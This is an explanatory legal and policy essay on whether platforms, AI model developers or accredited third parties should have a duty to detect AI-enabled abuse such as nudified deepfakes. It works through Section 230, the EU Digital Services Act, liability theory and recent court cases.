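# Who should have the duty to detect AI-enabled abuse: platforms, model developers or accredited third parties

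## What a duty to detect is, and who could carry it

AI-enabled abuse is harmful or illegal conduct that a person carries out using an AI system. Fraud and sexual images of people who never agreed to them are common forms, and some people have used AI to plan violence. Several companies usually stand between the abuser and the victim. One trained the model, another rents out the computers it runs on, another built an app around it, and another runs the social network where the result appears. Any of them might notice the abuse. A duty to detect is a legal obligation on one or more of them to look for it.

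Lawmakers have often chosen a weaker or different rule instead of a duty to detect, such as requiring a company to remove an image once the victim reports it. People arguing about who should be responsible tend to shift from one kind of rule to another, and a single case makes the differences easier to see.

### One image, five parties

In a hypothetical case, a university student copies a classmate's photo from a social media profile and uploads it to a photo-editing app. Both students are adults. The app maker has no image model of its own, so it sends the photo and the student's instruction to remove the clothes to a model that another company developed and that runs on a cloud provider's machines. The model returns a nude image within minutes. The student posts it on a social network from a throwaway account, and other students share it. The classmate finds out the next day and contacts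 a hotline for image abuse.

Tools that turn an uploaded photo of a real person into a nude image or video are cheap and easy to find. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from ISD, a research organisation that studies online harms, counted 181 websites that do this. Together they drew over 40 million visitors a month, with prices as low as a dollar an image. The victims are often private people. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 AI-made sexual items on the message board 4chan and found that 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, against 4.7% in earlier studies. Some of that gap may arise because the earlier studies covered dedicated nudify sites and collections of models instead of a message board.

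Policy writers call the chain of companies the AI stack. Each company in it has a different view of the classmate's image, and so does the hotline outside it.

| Party | What it can see | When | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The photo, the instruction and the result, if it runs the model itself; nothing, if others run a downloaded copy | While the model makes the image | That image, and the app's access to the model |
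| Model host or cloud provider | The app maker's account and traffic; the images only if it inspects its customer's data | From the day the app maker opens an account | The whole app, lawful uses included |
| App maker (the "deployer") | The photo, the instruction, the result and the user's account | Before the image exists | The request, the user's account, or the feature itself |
| Platform | The post, the account behind it and how far it spreads; nothing about how the user made it | From the moment of posting | Spread on its own service, but not copies elsewhere |
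| Outside hotline | Whatever the victim or a witness sends in | Usually after the image has spread | Nothing directly; it can alert the others |

Whether a developer can detect abuse depends almost entirely on who runs the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it or see what people do with it. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, mapped eleven kinds of technology behind sexual deepfakes, from training data to payment processors. They cite a count of almost 35,000 "deepfake" variants of open-weight image models, most of them sexual, on sites where programmers share models. They also note that nudify apps do not name the model they use. An investigator who starts from a posted image can therefore trace it to the app but not to the model's developer, which makes a duty on developers hard to enforce.

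Hosts see less of any one image, but there are fewer hosts. For Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, journalists checked 85 nudify sites and concluded from the source code that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of them. Hosts have real but blunt power over such sites. Mr.DeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes with over 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off, as Ding and colleagues recount.

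Sometimes one firm has several of the roles in the table. In late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of X's sister business xAI, to undress people in photos, and Grok posted the results in the comments. The same group owned the model, the app and the platform, so it could not claim that another company held the evidence. After X limited the chatbot to paying subscribers, free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website and mobile app.

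### Five obligations

*Shielding the Messengers* (2012), by the American digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, already separated liability for what users post from obligations to filter or block it. The list has to be longer for AI. A law can oblige a company to look for abuse, act on a notice, report what it finds to the authorities, build in safeguards, or pay for harm, and it can impose any one of these obligations without the other four.

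The obligation to act on a notice is the easiest to find in existing law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a United States federal law of 2025, requires platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a report. In the classmate's case, the platform does not have to scan uploads under the Act, or remove the image before someone reports it. The removal rule does not apply to the app maker or the developer.

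A law could require a platform only to look for abuse, though that would be odd. The platform would have to scan uploads for sexual images of real people, but if it found the classmate's picture and left it up, it would still have complied.

A duty to report can also stand alone. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) describes a proposal by Gadinis and Mangels, modelled on money-laundering rules, that would require professionals to report suspicious clients to regulators but not to do anything more to stop them. Under such a rule, an app maker could tell the police about the user's request and still deliver the image. If the classmate were seventeen, the image would be child sexual abuse material (CSAM). American federal law already requires a provider that learns of such material to report it, but the statute does not require the provider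 to search for it.

Safeguards concern how a company builds its product. A developer that trains its model so that it cannot produce nudes from a real person's photo, for example, prevents the harm without monitoring anyone. A 2025 Arkansas law lets the state's attorney general sue the provider or developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the company had no reasonable safeguards. Minnesota went further in May 2026 and prohibited websites and apps from offering nudification at all, though Ding and colleagues read the ban as not covering the underlying models.

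The remaining option is payment. A court could order the app maker to compensate the classmate under a rule that sets no requirements for scanning, reporting or design. The company would know that images like this one cost it money, and could decide for itself how to respond.

These distinctions are harder to draw in an AI product than on paper. A filter that blocks requests to undress people is a safeguard, but it works by examining every request. In March 2026 the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. Tran (2026) argues in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that a narrow design rule would probably survive such a standard, but that a developer could attack a duty of ongoing monitoring as a penalty for what its users did.

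Ding and colleagues read 63 American state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that only five explicitly targeted technology companies or tools. The great majority applied to the individuals who make, request or share the images.

### Knowledge and fault

Many obligations begin only when a company knows something, so it matters a great deal what counts as knowing. Actual knowledge means someone at the company is aware of the particular image, for instance because a moderator has opened the classmate's report. Constructive knowledge means the law treats the company as aware because it had good reason to be. American defamation law uses this second standard for distributors such as booksellers, who are liable if they "know or have reason to know" that the material is defamatory (Zittrain, 2006, *A History of Online Gatekeeping*). Publishers, who edit what they print, face a stricter rule.

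Courts have also treated wilful blindness as knowledge. Spier and Van Loo (2025) explain in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that, in copyright cases, this covers a platform that is aware of a high probability of infringement and consciously avoids confirming it. An app maker that sees the word "undress" in thousands of requests and then switches off its logs would be close to that position.

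Fault is a separate matter from knowledge. Under negligence a company pays only if it took less care than it reasonably should have. A common test, which Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) set out in an encyclopedia entry on liability rules, comes from the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident that it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Say that a check on uploaded photos would cost the app maker $20,000 a year and would remove a 10% yearly chance of a $500,000 harm. The expected loss is $50,000, so leaving the check out is negligent. (The figures are invented, and putting a price on the classmate's humiliation is the hard part.)

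Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Strict liability and negligence can both lead a company to take the right amount of care, but they can lead it to different decisions about whether to be in the business. In an example from Schäfer and Schönenberger, an activity is worth 100 to the company, proper care costs 80, and even with that care the expected harm to others is 30. Under negligence, the company takes care, owes nothing and keeps 20, while its victims bear the 30, so society is 10 worse off. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay the 30, so it would give up the activity.

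Strict liability can discourage detection. Drawing on work by Jennifer Arlen, Kraakman (1998) explains in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* that a firm may monitor too little, or not at all, if what it learns makes a finding of liability more likely. The argument was about firms and their employees, but it also applies to a platform and its users wherever the platform's own records would be the best evidence against it. A negligence rule that penalises the failure to monitor avoids the problem, and a strict rule can too if the law protects a company's internal audits.

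### The cheapest cost avoider

That leaves the question of which company should have the duty. Economists of law usually begin with Guido Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could prevent an accident at the lowest cost. If people could bargain freely in advance, they would arrange for that party to prevent it. Strangers cannot do that, so on this view courts should put the cost of the accident on that party directly, whether it is the injurer, the victim or somebody else.

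At first glance, this is a reason not to give the duty to companies at all. Spier and Van Loo use almost the same case: a person thinking of uploading a deepfake sex video can refrain without spending anything, while a platform has to buy technology or pay staff to find it. The argument for involving the platform applies when legal threats don't deter the user. Many abusers are anonymous, abroad or unable to pay damages, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. Legal threats are more likely to work in the classmate's case than in most, because the victim may well guess who did it and both students live under the same law, but a student is still unlikely to be able to pay.

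Victims are poorly placed to prevent the abuse, because protecting themselves can mean giving up ordinary things. Schools in Australia and South Korea, for example, have let students take their photos out of the yearbook for fear of deepfakes. A victim may not use the app or the social network at all, and Spier and Van Loo argue that the case for liability is strongest with bystanders like this, because a company loses no customers by failing to protect them. They add that a court should consider what a platform could do at reasonable cost, not what it has done so far. Otherwise a company could improve its legal position by making no effort to detect abuse.

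Too much liability can make platforms remove content that should stay up. In one of the paper's examples, some content is worth 15 to users and 30 to the platform, and does 40 of harm to others. It should stay up because its total benefit of 45 exceeds the harm, but a platform that had to pay the full 40 would remove it, since its own benefit is only 30. This argument for limiting liability matters for a general photo editor with millions of lawful users, but it offers little defense for an app whose only function is to undress people.

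### Gatekeepers

The other idea, gatekeeper liability, comes from Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986). It penalises people who cooperate with someone else's wrongdoing when they could disrupt it by refusing. The standard example of a gatekeeper is an accountant, who can refuse to sign false accounts. Gatekeeper liability is already common outside technology. *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (Van Loo, 2020) finds that environmental, employment and consumer law all require large companies to police the firms they deal with.

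Kraakman set four conditions, which Zittrain quotes and applies to the internet. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must be unable to deter it. Second, the gatekeeper must lack enough reason of its own to stop the misconduct. Third, it must be able and willing to stop the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer could turn to other suppliers. Fourth, legal rules must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman weighed these conditions against the burden on innocent third parties, who here are the people whose ordinary photos a company would have to check.

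The classmate's case meets the first two conditions fairly well. The third is harder to meet, because a gatekeeper's main tool is to withhold its service, and that achieves little if the wrongdoer can easily use another. A user can choose from 181 nudify sites, so a refusal by one app may delay them by only a few minutes. Open-weight models weaken a model developer's power to refuse in the same way. Zittrain described a similar problem in 2006, when file-sharing software no longer needed a central service that a court could shut down, and predicted that regulators would turn to the software's developers.

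The two ideas can point to different companies. The app maker looks like the cheapest avoider, since it has the photo and the instruction before the image exists. But if its business is selling nudes of real people, it is no gatekeeper, and the useful gatekeeper is the host or the platform. By contrast, the maker of a general-purpose editor could plausibly add safeguards. ISD found online guides recommending ordinary image and face-swap tools for making such nudes, and these tools were not built for that purpose but seemed to lack safeguards against it.

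### Four answers

Lawmakers and scholars have proposed four main ways to assign the duty.

- No company has a legal duty to look, and responsibility stays with the person who commits the abuse; the best-known law in this spirit is Section 230, the American statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post.
- Platforms carry the duty, because the material reaches the public through them; the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the main example of a law built around platforms.
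- Model developers carry it, by watching for misuse of the models they run or by making the models harder to misuse.
- Accredited third parties do the looking, as with the DSA's trusted flaggers, expert bodies whose notices platforms must handle first.

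## The case for no legal duty: Section 230

Section 230 grew out of two American defamation cases. CompuServe, an early online service, did not review what people published in its forums, and in 1991 a federal court treated it like a bookseller with no reason to know about a libel on its shelves. Its competitor Prodigy deleted offensive posts and promoted itself as a family service. In 1995 a New York court held that this made Prodigy a publisher, which could be liable for posts its staff had never noticed. Under the two rulings, an online service could reduce its risk of liability by not moderating.

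Two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Chris Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 in response, and Congress passed it in 1996. Its title in the U.S. Code is *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, and one of its stated aims is "to remove disincentives for the development and utilization of blocking and filtering technologies". So Cox and Wyden wanted companies to screen for bad material, and expected them to do more of it voluntarily once nobody could use that screening against them in court.

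### What the statute protects

Subsection (c)(1) covers material that stays up. It bars treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" (almost any website, app or internet provider) as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. In the classmate's case, the student posted the nude image, so a claim against the social network for defamation or invasion of privacy would normally fail at the outset.

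Subsection (c)(2) protects a company from liability for restricting, voluntarily and in good faith, material it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects the material. It also protects companies that supply filtering tools to others. Courts have set some limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* brief, a company that removes content for anticompetitive or pretextual reasons does not act in good faith.

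Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for some sex-trafficking claims. Congress can also create new duties by passing another statute, as it did with the TAKE IT DOWN Act. States have much less power to do so, because Section 230 overrides any state or local law inconsistent with it.

Judges have used that clause against rules that would make platforms monitor or remove content. A California law gave social media companies 72 hours to remove election deepfakes after a report, and a federal judge found that it violated Section 230, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. But MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that a judge threw out X's Section 230 claim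 against a Minnesota law that makes it a crime to share an election deepfake knowingly and with intent to do harm.

*A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* covers two cases about holiday rentals that come closer to a duty to detect. Clark County in Nevada told Airbnb to verify listings before publishing them and to monitor them afterwards. A federal court found that this "duty to monitor" came from Airbnb's role as a publisher, so Section 230 applied. New Orleans told Airbnb to check a listing's registration before taking a booking, and that rule survived because it only stopped Airbnb from earning a fee on unlawful rentals. Eric Goldman, the Santa Clara University law professor who wrote the roundup and one of Section 230's most persistent defenders, disagrees with the second ruling. By the logic of the New Orleans ruling, a state might do better to regulate payments for a nudification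 service than the images on a social network.

Private plaintiffs have struggled too. In Amy v. Apple, people who appear in child sexual abuse material sued Apple for not using NeuralHash, a tool for detecting known abuse images, or anything similar. They called the omission a design defect. In October 2025 a federal court in California cited an earlier case in which it had rejected the same arguments. It saw problems with the plaintiffs' case under Section 230 and with their allegations about what Apple knew.

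### Why notice makes no difference

Subsection (c)(1) has no exception for a company that knows about a harmful post. The issue in Zeran v. AOL was whether courts should read one into it. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received death threats. He complained to AOL, which removed the first post, but more appeared. He sued the company for acting too slowly and for failing to screen out the later posts.

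Zeran argued that AOL was at least a distributor, like a bookseller, and so became liable once he complained. A federal appeals court rejected this in 1997. It held that distributor liability is a kind of publisher liability, so Section 230 rules out both.

The judges gave two practical reasons. First, anyone can send a complaint for free, but a company has to spend money to investigate it, so a company that faced liability after every notice would tend to delete whatever people complained about. Second, a company that searched its own service would keep putting itself on notice, so it would have reason to search less. Kraakman described the same problem with employers who monitor their staff. Other courts followed Zeran, and the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) reports that they have used the immunity to block a wide variety of lawsuits.

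The worry about searching has much less force against a law that penalises a company for failing to look.

### The speech argument

The usual objection to an outright duty is that it would lead platforms to delete lawful speech. Legal scholars call it collateral censorship when a company silences a user to protect itself. A platform earns very little from any single post but could face an expensive lawsuit over it, so it has good reason to delete lawful posts that look risky. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, makes this case in *On Its 30th Birthday, Section 230 Remains The Lynchpin For Users' Speech* (2026). EFF expects companies would not defend their users' lawful speech in court, and that only the biggest services could afford the lawsuits. It thinks a notice-and-takedown system would also lead to wrongful removals, as American copyright law already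 does.

EFF thinks compulsory review before publication would be worse. Its *Op-ed* (2026) predicts "the most vanilla, anodyne internet imaginable" and argues that human expression is too dependent on context for AI to vet. That probably underrates current models, which can follow the context of a post fairly well but often lack facts from outside it. A model cannot tell from a nude image whether the woman in it agreed to its publication, or from an accusation of theft whether the accusation is true. The speech argument is therefore strongest for defamation, weaker for sexual deepfakes of adults, and weakest for child sexual abuse material, where consent is irrelevant.

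Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, argues that Section 230's real benefit to companies is getting bad cases thrown out early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, made that harder by holding in California v. Meta that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. Writing for EFF, Cope (2026) criticises the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, explaining that an immunity from suit gets a defendant out of a case early, while a defence to liability may only help after years of litigation. A small forum, unlike Meta, probably can't afford that. If fear of legal bills drives collateral censorship, small services in the western states should now start removing more content, and researchers could check whether they do.

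### Without the immunity

Repealing Section 230 would not by itself oblige anyone to look for abuse. The statute blocks lawsuits, but without it, a plaintiff would still have to show that the company did something legally wrong. American negligence law does not usually require people to protect strangers from third parties unless a special relationship exists between them.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023). An ISIS gunman had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, and one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism law. The family argued that the companies were liable for aiding and abetting because they knew ISIS was using their services and did too little to find and remove its accounts. The justices ruled unanimously for the companies, without relying on Section 230. They found that the recommendation algorithms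 treated ISIS content like any other. They also saw no duty for communication services to cut off customers they discovered were using the service for illegal purposes. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, compares the companies to the owner of a pipe, who is not responsible for the water in it.

Taamneh interpreted one federal statute, and state courts could reach a different result under their own negligence law. But if Congress repealed Section 230 without replacing it, many courts would probably return to the old rule for distributors. Companies would then be in roughly the same position as CompuServe and Prodigy in 1995, and would have some reason to avoid looking for abuse.

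### Whether the immunity covers generative AI

Section 230 protects a company only against claims over information from "another information content provider". The statute defines a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Two parties can therefore be providers of the same content, and a company that helped create it loses protection for it.

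Under the material contribution test, courts deny a company immunity if it contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The test comes largely from a 2008 Ninth Circuit case about the website Roommates.com, which required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. The court held that the site had contributed to the alleged housing discrimination and was not immune for that part. The site remained immune for what users wrote in an open-ended comment box.

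In the classmate's case, the photo was lawful until the model added a naked body. On a plain reading, the social network keeps its immunity, but the app maker loses its own, and the model developer probably does too. Cox has taken the same view of chatbots. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) quotes his 2023 remark about illegal content that ChatGPT creates: "Section 230 will not be a defense."

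The contrary argument is that a model is a neutral tool. A general image model will draw a landscape or a nude depending on what the user asks for, and the unlawful idea comes from the user. The statute's text gives this argument some support, since its definition of an interactive computer service includes software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or translate it. A model arguably does that with a user's photo and instruction. There is also precedent for protecting neutral features. Lawfare, a legal publication, cites the Ninth Circuit's Dyroff decision, which gave a website immunity for "content-neutral tools" that helped users communicate.

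The law professor Jess Miers, whom Brown interviewed, accepts this only in part. She argues that developers control their chatbots tightly enough to be at least partial creators of the output. But she finds it hard to justify liability when a developer had reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately got around them, and she thinks generative AI will eventually need its own immunity. Eugene Volokh, another law professor, has pointed out that if Section 230 covered a chatbot's own libels, the victim would have no one to sue. That problem is serious when a chatbot invents a crime that nobody asked about, but less so for nudified images, because the victim can at least try to sue the user.

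Most of the relevant rulings concern advertising. In Forrest v. Meta (2024), the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over Facebook ads in which scammers used his likeness to sell fake cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta's tools, some of them generative AI, determined what the finished ads looked like. A federal judge in California declined to dismiss the case, because there was a factual dispute over Meta's part in making the ads.

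Bouck v. Meta went further. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of the ruling. Scammers had promoted the shares of a small company, China Liberal Education Holdings, and left their victims with nearly worthless stock. Facebook and Instagram ads led the victims to WhatsApp groups, and at least 86 versions of the ads featured Savita Subramanian, a prominent market analyst at Bank of America. The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that writes and alters ads with generative AI. When a Reuters journalist tested the tool by asking for an ad about making 10% a week, it added lines of its own, such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

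Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything unlawful. In March 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg rejected this argument. He accepted that the scammers had inspired the language but called it "still the creation of Meta". *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) explains that a service may structure the information that users provide but may not create the information itself. Because the judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, he took the plaintiffs' allegations as true. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call the reasoning unprecedented in the Ninth Circuit and note that he could have relied on material contribution without treating Meta as the ads' creator.

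On the same day, Seeborg dismissed Suddeth v. Meta, a suit by people whom scammers had impersonated in similar ads. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's algorithm had amplified the ads, and Seeborg held that Section 230 protected amplification. The two cases involved the same judge, company and kind of fraud, and differed mainly in whether the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had helped to write the ads. The Suddeth plaintiffs have since narrowed their case to impersonation inside WhatsApp chats, and The Next Web (2026) reported in August that Meta was invoking Section 230 again.

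Bouck also revived the problem that Cox and Wyden had tried to solve. Meta reviews ads before it runs them, mostly with software. Seeborg found some of these ads so ridiculous that a jury could infer from their approval that Meta actually knew of the fraud, and he didn't excuse Meta because software had done the review. By that reasoning, Meta would have been safer if it hadn't reviewed ads. He added that Meta might have learned of the fraud even earlier, when a scammer typed the request into the AI tool. If other courts agree, a company that runs a model could face claims that it knew about every abusive prompt. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, complains that the judge barely considered what it means for a machine to know something.

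Getting past Section 230 did not help the victims. They had argued that Meta itself made false statements that led them to buy shares. In June, Seeborg ruled that this argument made their case a securities suit, and a federal statute bars such suits when they are brought under state law. In July, another judge dismissed two similar cases, Daigneau and Irving, for the same reason.

Companies that use AI only to moderate content are in a stronger position. In Ryan v. X Corp. (2024), a federal court in California ruled that X did not lose its immunity by using generative AI for moderation. Under that ruling, a platform can search with AI without being treated as the author of what it finds, although Bouck leaves open what the search might later prove about the platform's knowledge.

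Unlike these cases, Garcia v. Character Technologies concerned a chatbot's own conversation. A Florida mother sued the maker of the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months, killed himself. The company relied on the First Amendment and did not invoke Section 230. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court considered the immunity. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, courts in the early generative AI cases have tended to apply ordinary legal principles to a system's design without discussing Section 230. However, a 2026 resolution in the California Assembly, *CA AR117*, says that large technology companies have begun to claim the immunity in court for their chatbots' output.

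Lawsuits over Grok could give a clearer answer. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes one in which three X users say that they posted ordinary photos of themselves in early January 2026 and that Grok published sexualised versions. A fourth plaintiff says her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor. So far the two sides have fought mostly about where and when to hold the case, and the judge has refused xAI's requests to pause it or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). In March, three Tennessee teenagers filed another suit, which *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identifies as a possible test of Section 230.

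xAI has also sued to block Minnesota's ban on nudification. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment arguments in that case. On 4 September 2026 the court refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed before suing, and xAI appealed. The ban remains in force, with penalties of $500,000 per violation.

Other recent rulings suggest that the immunity still covers ordinary hosting but is weakening for product design. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's app store, though Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* notes that the plaintiffs may amend it. A month earlier, a New Mexico state court held that Section 230 does not protect Meta's product design, algorithms and engagement features, according to Crowell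 & Moring's follow-up to *The Pipe, Not the Posts*.

### Bills in Congress

Several pending bills would end the immunity. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, lists one in the Senate, from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, and two in the House, from Harriet Hageman and Jimmy Patronis. The Senate bill, the Sunset Section 230 Act, would repeal the law two years after enactment. One of the House bills would repeal it on 31 December 2026, but the Free Speech Coalition's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* page lists no progress on the bill since its introduction in December 2025. Supporters of these bills hope a deadline will force Congress to agree on a replacement.

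Narrower bills would clarify liability for deepfakes or remove protection for algorithmic recommendations. Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* has a separate category for bills that make companies accept new obligations, such as a duty of care, in exchange for Section 230 protection. Such a bill could require detection, which outright repeal would not.

Congress has not passed a bill that excludes all generative AI from Section 230. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed one in 2023, but it lapsed with that Congress. Brown opposes a blanket exclusion because the user's contribution to the output varies so much from case to case, and because small companies might withdraw useful products to avoid the legal risk. Any of the pending bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will also lapse.

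## The case for platforms: the Digital Services Act

The nude image does the classmate most harm once other people see it, and the social network largely controls how many do. Its software promotes some posts over others, and its staff can remove a post for everyone at once. An image made with the same model and the same instruction could reach five people or five million, depending largely on the platform. This control over reach is the main reason for giving platforms the duty to detect.

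Platforms also see output from every model, while a developer that monitors only its own service can't see images made with a rival's model or with an open-weight model on someone's home computer. A social network can usually judge an uploaded image without knowing which tool made it. Large platforms have also run moderation systems for years, with reporting buttons, human reviewers and software that scans uploads. Adding sexual deepfakes to that work should cost them much less than it would cost a small app maker to build such a system from nothing.

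The argument is weaker where the abuse stays out of public view. In the Bouck case, the ads ran on Facebook and Instagram but led the victims into WhatsApp groups. Someone who asks a chatbot for help planning an attack may never post anything. Platforms also always detect abuse late, because by the time the network detects the classmate's image, the student can post it elsewhere.

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives companies more duties the more they do to spread content. Every intermediary, including internet providers, has a few. Hosting services, including cloud providers, store information for their users and have more. Online platforms, which are hosts that also show the information to the public, have more still. The heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Verfassungsblog's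 *Searching for Answers* (2026), by Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, cites one estimate that these duties cost a single large platform $150 million and another of €260 million a year.

### One post under the DSA

Suppose that the social network has 60 million users in the EU, and that the law where the two students live prohibits sharing the image. (The DSA leaves it to other EU and national laws to decide what is illegal.)

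When the student posts the image, Article 6 exempts the network from liability for it as long as the network has no actual knowledge of the illegal content. If someone claims damages, the network must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. To stay exempt once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the image or block access to it. The network does not lose the exemption merely because it knows that people post deepfakes on its service, or because its recommendation system promoted one.

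Zeran would have had a better chance against AOL under this rule, because AOL would have lost its protection by responding slowly to a precise complaint. He would still have needed a national law that made AOL liable, since Article 6 can only remove liability.

The exemption in Article 6 is for services that stay neutral. According to the DSA's recitals (the numbered explanations before its articles), a provider loses the exemption if it takes an active role that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it, or if it offers its service mainly to facilitate illegal activity. So where undressing strangers with AI is illegal, a site that advertises this service could hardly rely on the exemption.

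Article 7 deals with the problem Cox and Wyden set out to solve. A company does not lose its exemption "solely" because it voluntarily searches for illegal content, if it does so diligently and in good faith. This protection is weaker than Section 230's because the recitals list a company's own investigations among the ways it can gain actual knowledge. If the network's software finds the classmate's image and a reviewer confirms what it is, the network has to act. *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (Keller, 2026) points out that a cautious platform therefore has reason to remove anything doubtful it finds. Keller directs platform regulation at a Stanford law programme and used to be a lawyer for Google.

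Article 8 prohibits any general obligation on the network to monitor what it stores or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. If the network doesn't search and nobody reports the image, it has broken none of the rules described so far.

The classmate's report changes that. Article 16 requires hosts of every size to give people an easy way to report illegal content electronically. The classmate explains why the image seems illegal and gives its exact location, their name and email address, and a statement of good faith. People who report child sexual abuse material can leave out their name. The network must confirm receipt, decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and tell the classmate what it decided. The DSA has no fixed deadline like the 48 hours in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

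A notice counts as actual knowledge only if a diligent host could see from it that the content is illegal "without a detailed legal examination". This partly answers the worry in Zeran that anyone could force a removal by complaining. A bare accusation of libel will rarely meet the standard, while a clear notice about a sexual deepfake often should. The network still has to take the classmate's word about consent, however. The DSA also gives the person who posted the image a statement of reasons and a right to appeal. Platforms must temporarily stop processing notices from people who keep sending obviously unfounded ones. Small platforms are exempt from the rules on appeals and abusive notices.

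Under Article 18, the network must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities if it becomes aware of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. If the student had posted a threat to attack the classmate, or if the classmate were seventeen, the network would probably have to report the case. The duty covers all hosts, including cloud providers, but it doesn't require them to search for such information, and hosts that don't search will seldom have anything to report.

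For most companies the process ends there. This network is over the threshold, so it must also follow Articles 34, 35 and 37. Article 34 requires it to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and also before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that the DSA, which has no single definition of the term, lists four categories: the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public security, and a mixed group that includes gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors. A steady flow of sexual deepfakes through the network's recommendations is a systemic risk, unlike a single picture of one student.

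Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the platform has found. These can include redesigning features, changing the recommendation system, handling certain notices faster and labelling realistic fakes. Under Article 37, the platform pays for an independent audit every year and must give the auditors access to its data and premises. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

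### Reducing risk without general monitoring

Articles 8 and 35 can conflict. Suppose the network's assessment finds thousands of sexual deepfakes, most of them unreported because the victims do not know they exist. Handling notices faster would not help those victims. Scanning uploads may be the only effective measure, but it closely resembles the general monitoring that Article 8 rules out.

One way to reconcile the two is to separate the result from the method. Article 35 obliges the network to reduce the risk but lets it choose how. If it chooses to scan, Article 7 protects the scanning as voluntary. In practice the choice may not be very free, because auditors and the European Commission, which enforces these duties, can reject the alternatives as ineffective. Gosztonyi, Galewska and Školkay (2024), in *Challenges of Monitoring Obligations in the European Union's Digital Services Act*,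 observe that the Commission has long stressed that such measures are voluntary, but they find it difficult to name any tool that would satisfy EU law without constant monitoring.

The other approach relies on the ban covering only "general" monitoring. The recitals allow monitoring obligations "in a specific case", and the EU's Court of Justice has spent more than a decade working out what that means. In 2011 it declined to make eBay monitor all its listings for counterfeit L'Oréal cosmetics. In 2016 it ruled that a court could require a German shopkeeper to put a password on his open wifi to deter piracy, but could not require him to monitor the traffic.

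The important case is Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook (2019), in which an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove a defamatory post and any others like it. The Court held that a national court could order this, and that searching for the copies counted as specific monitoring because software could find them. As Keller reads the ruling, monitoring becomes general once the platform has to judge for itself whether new content is legal.

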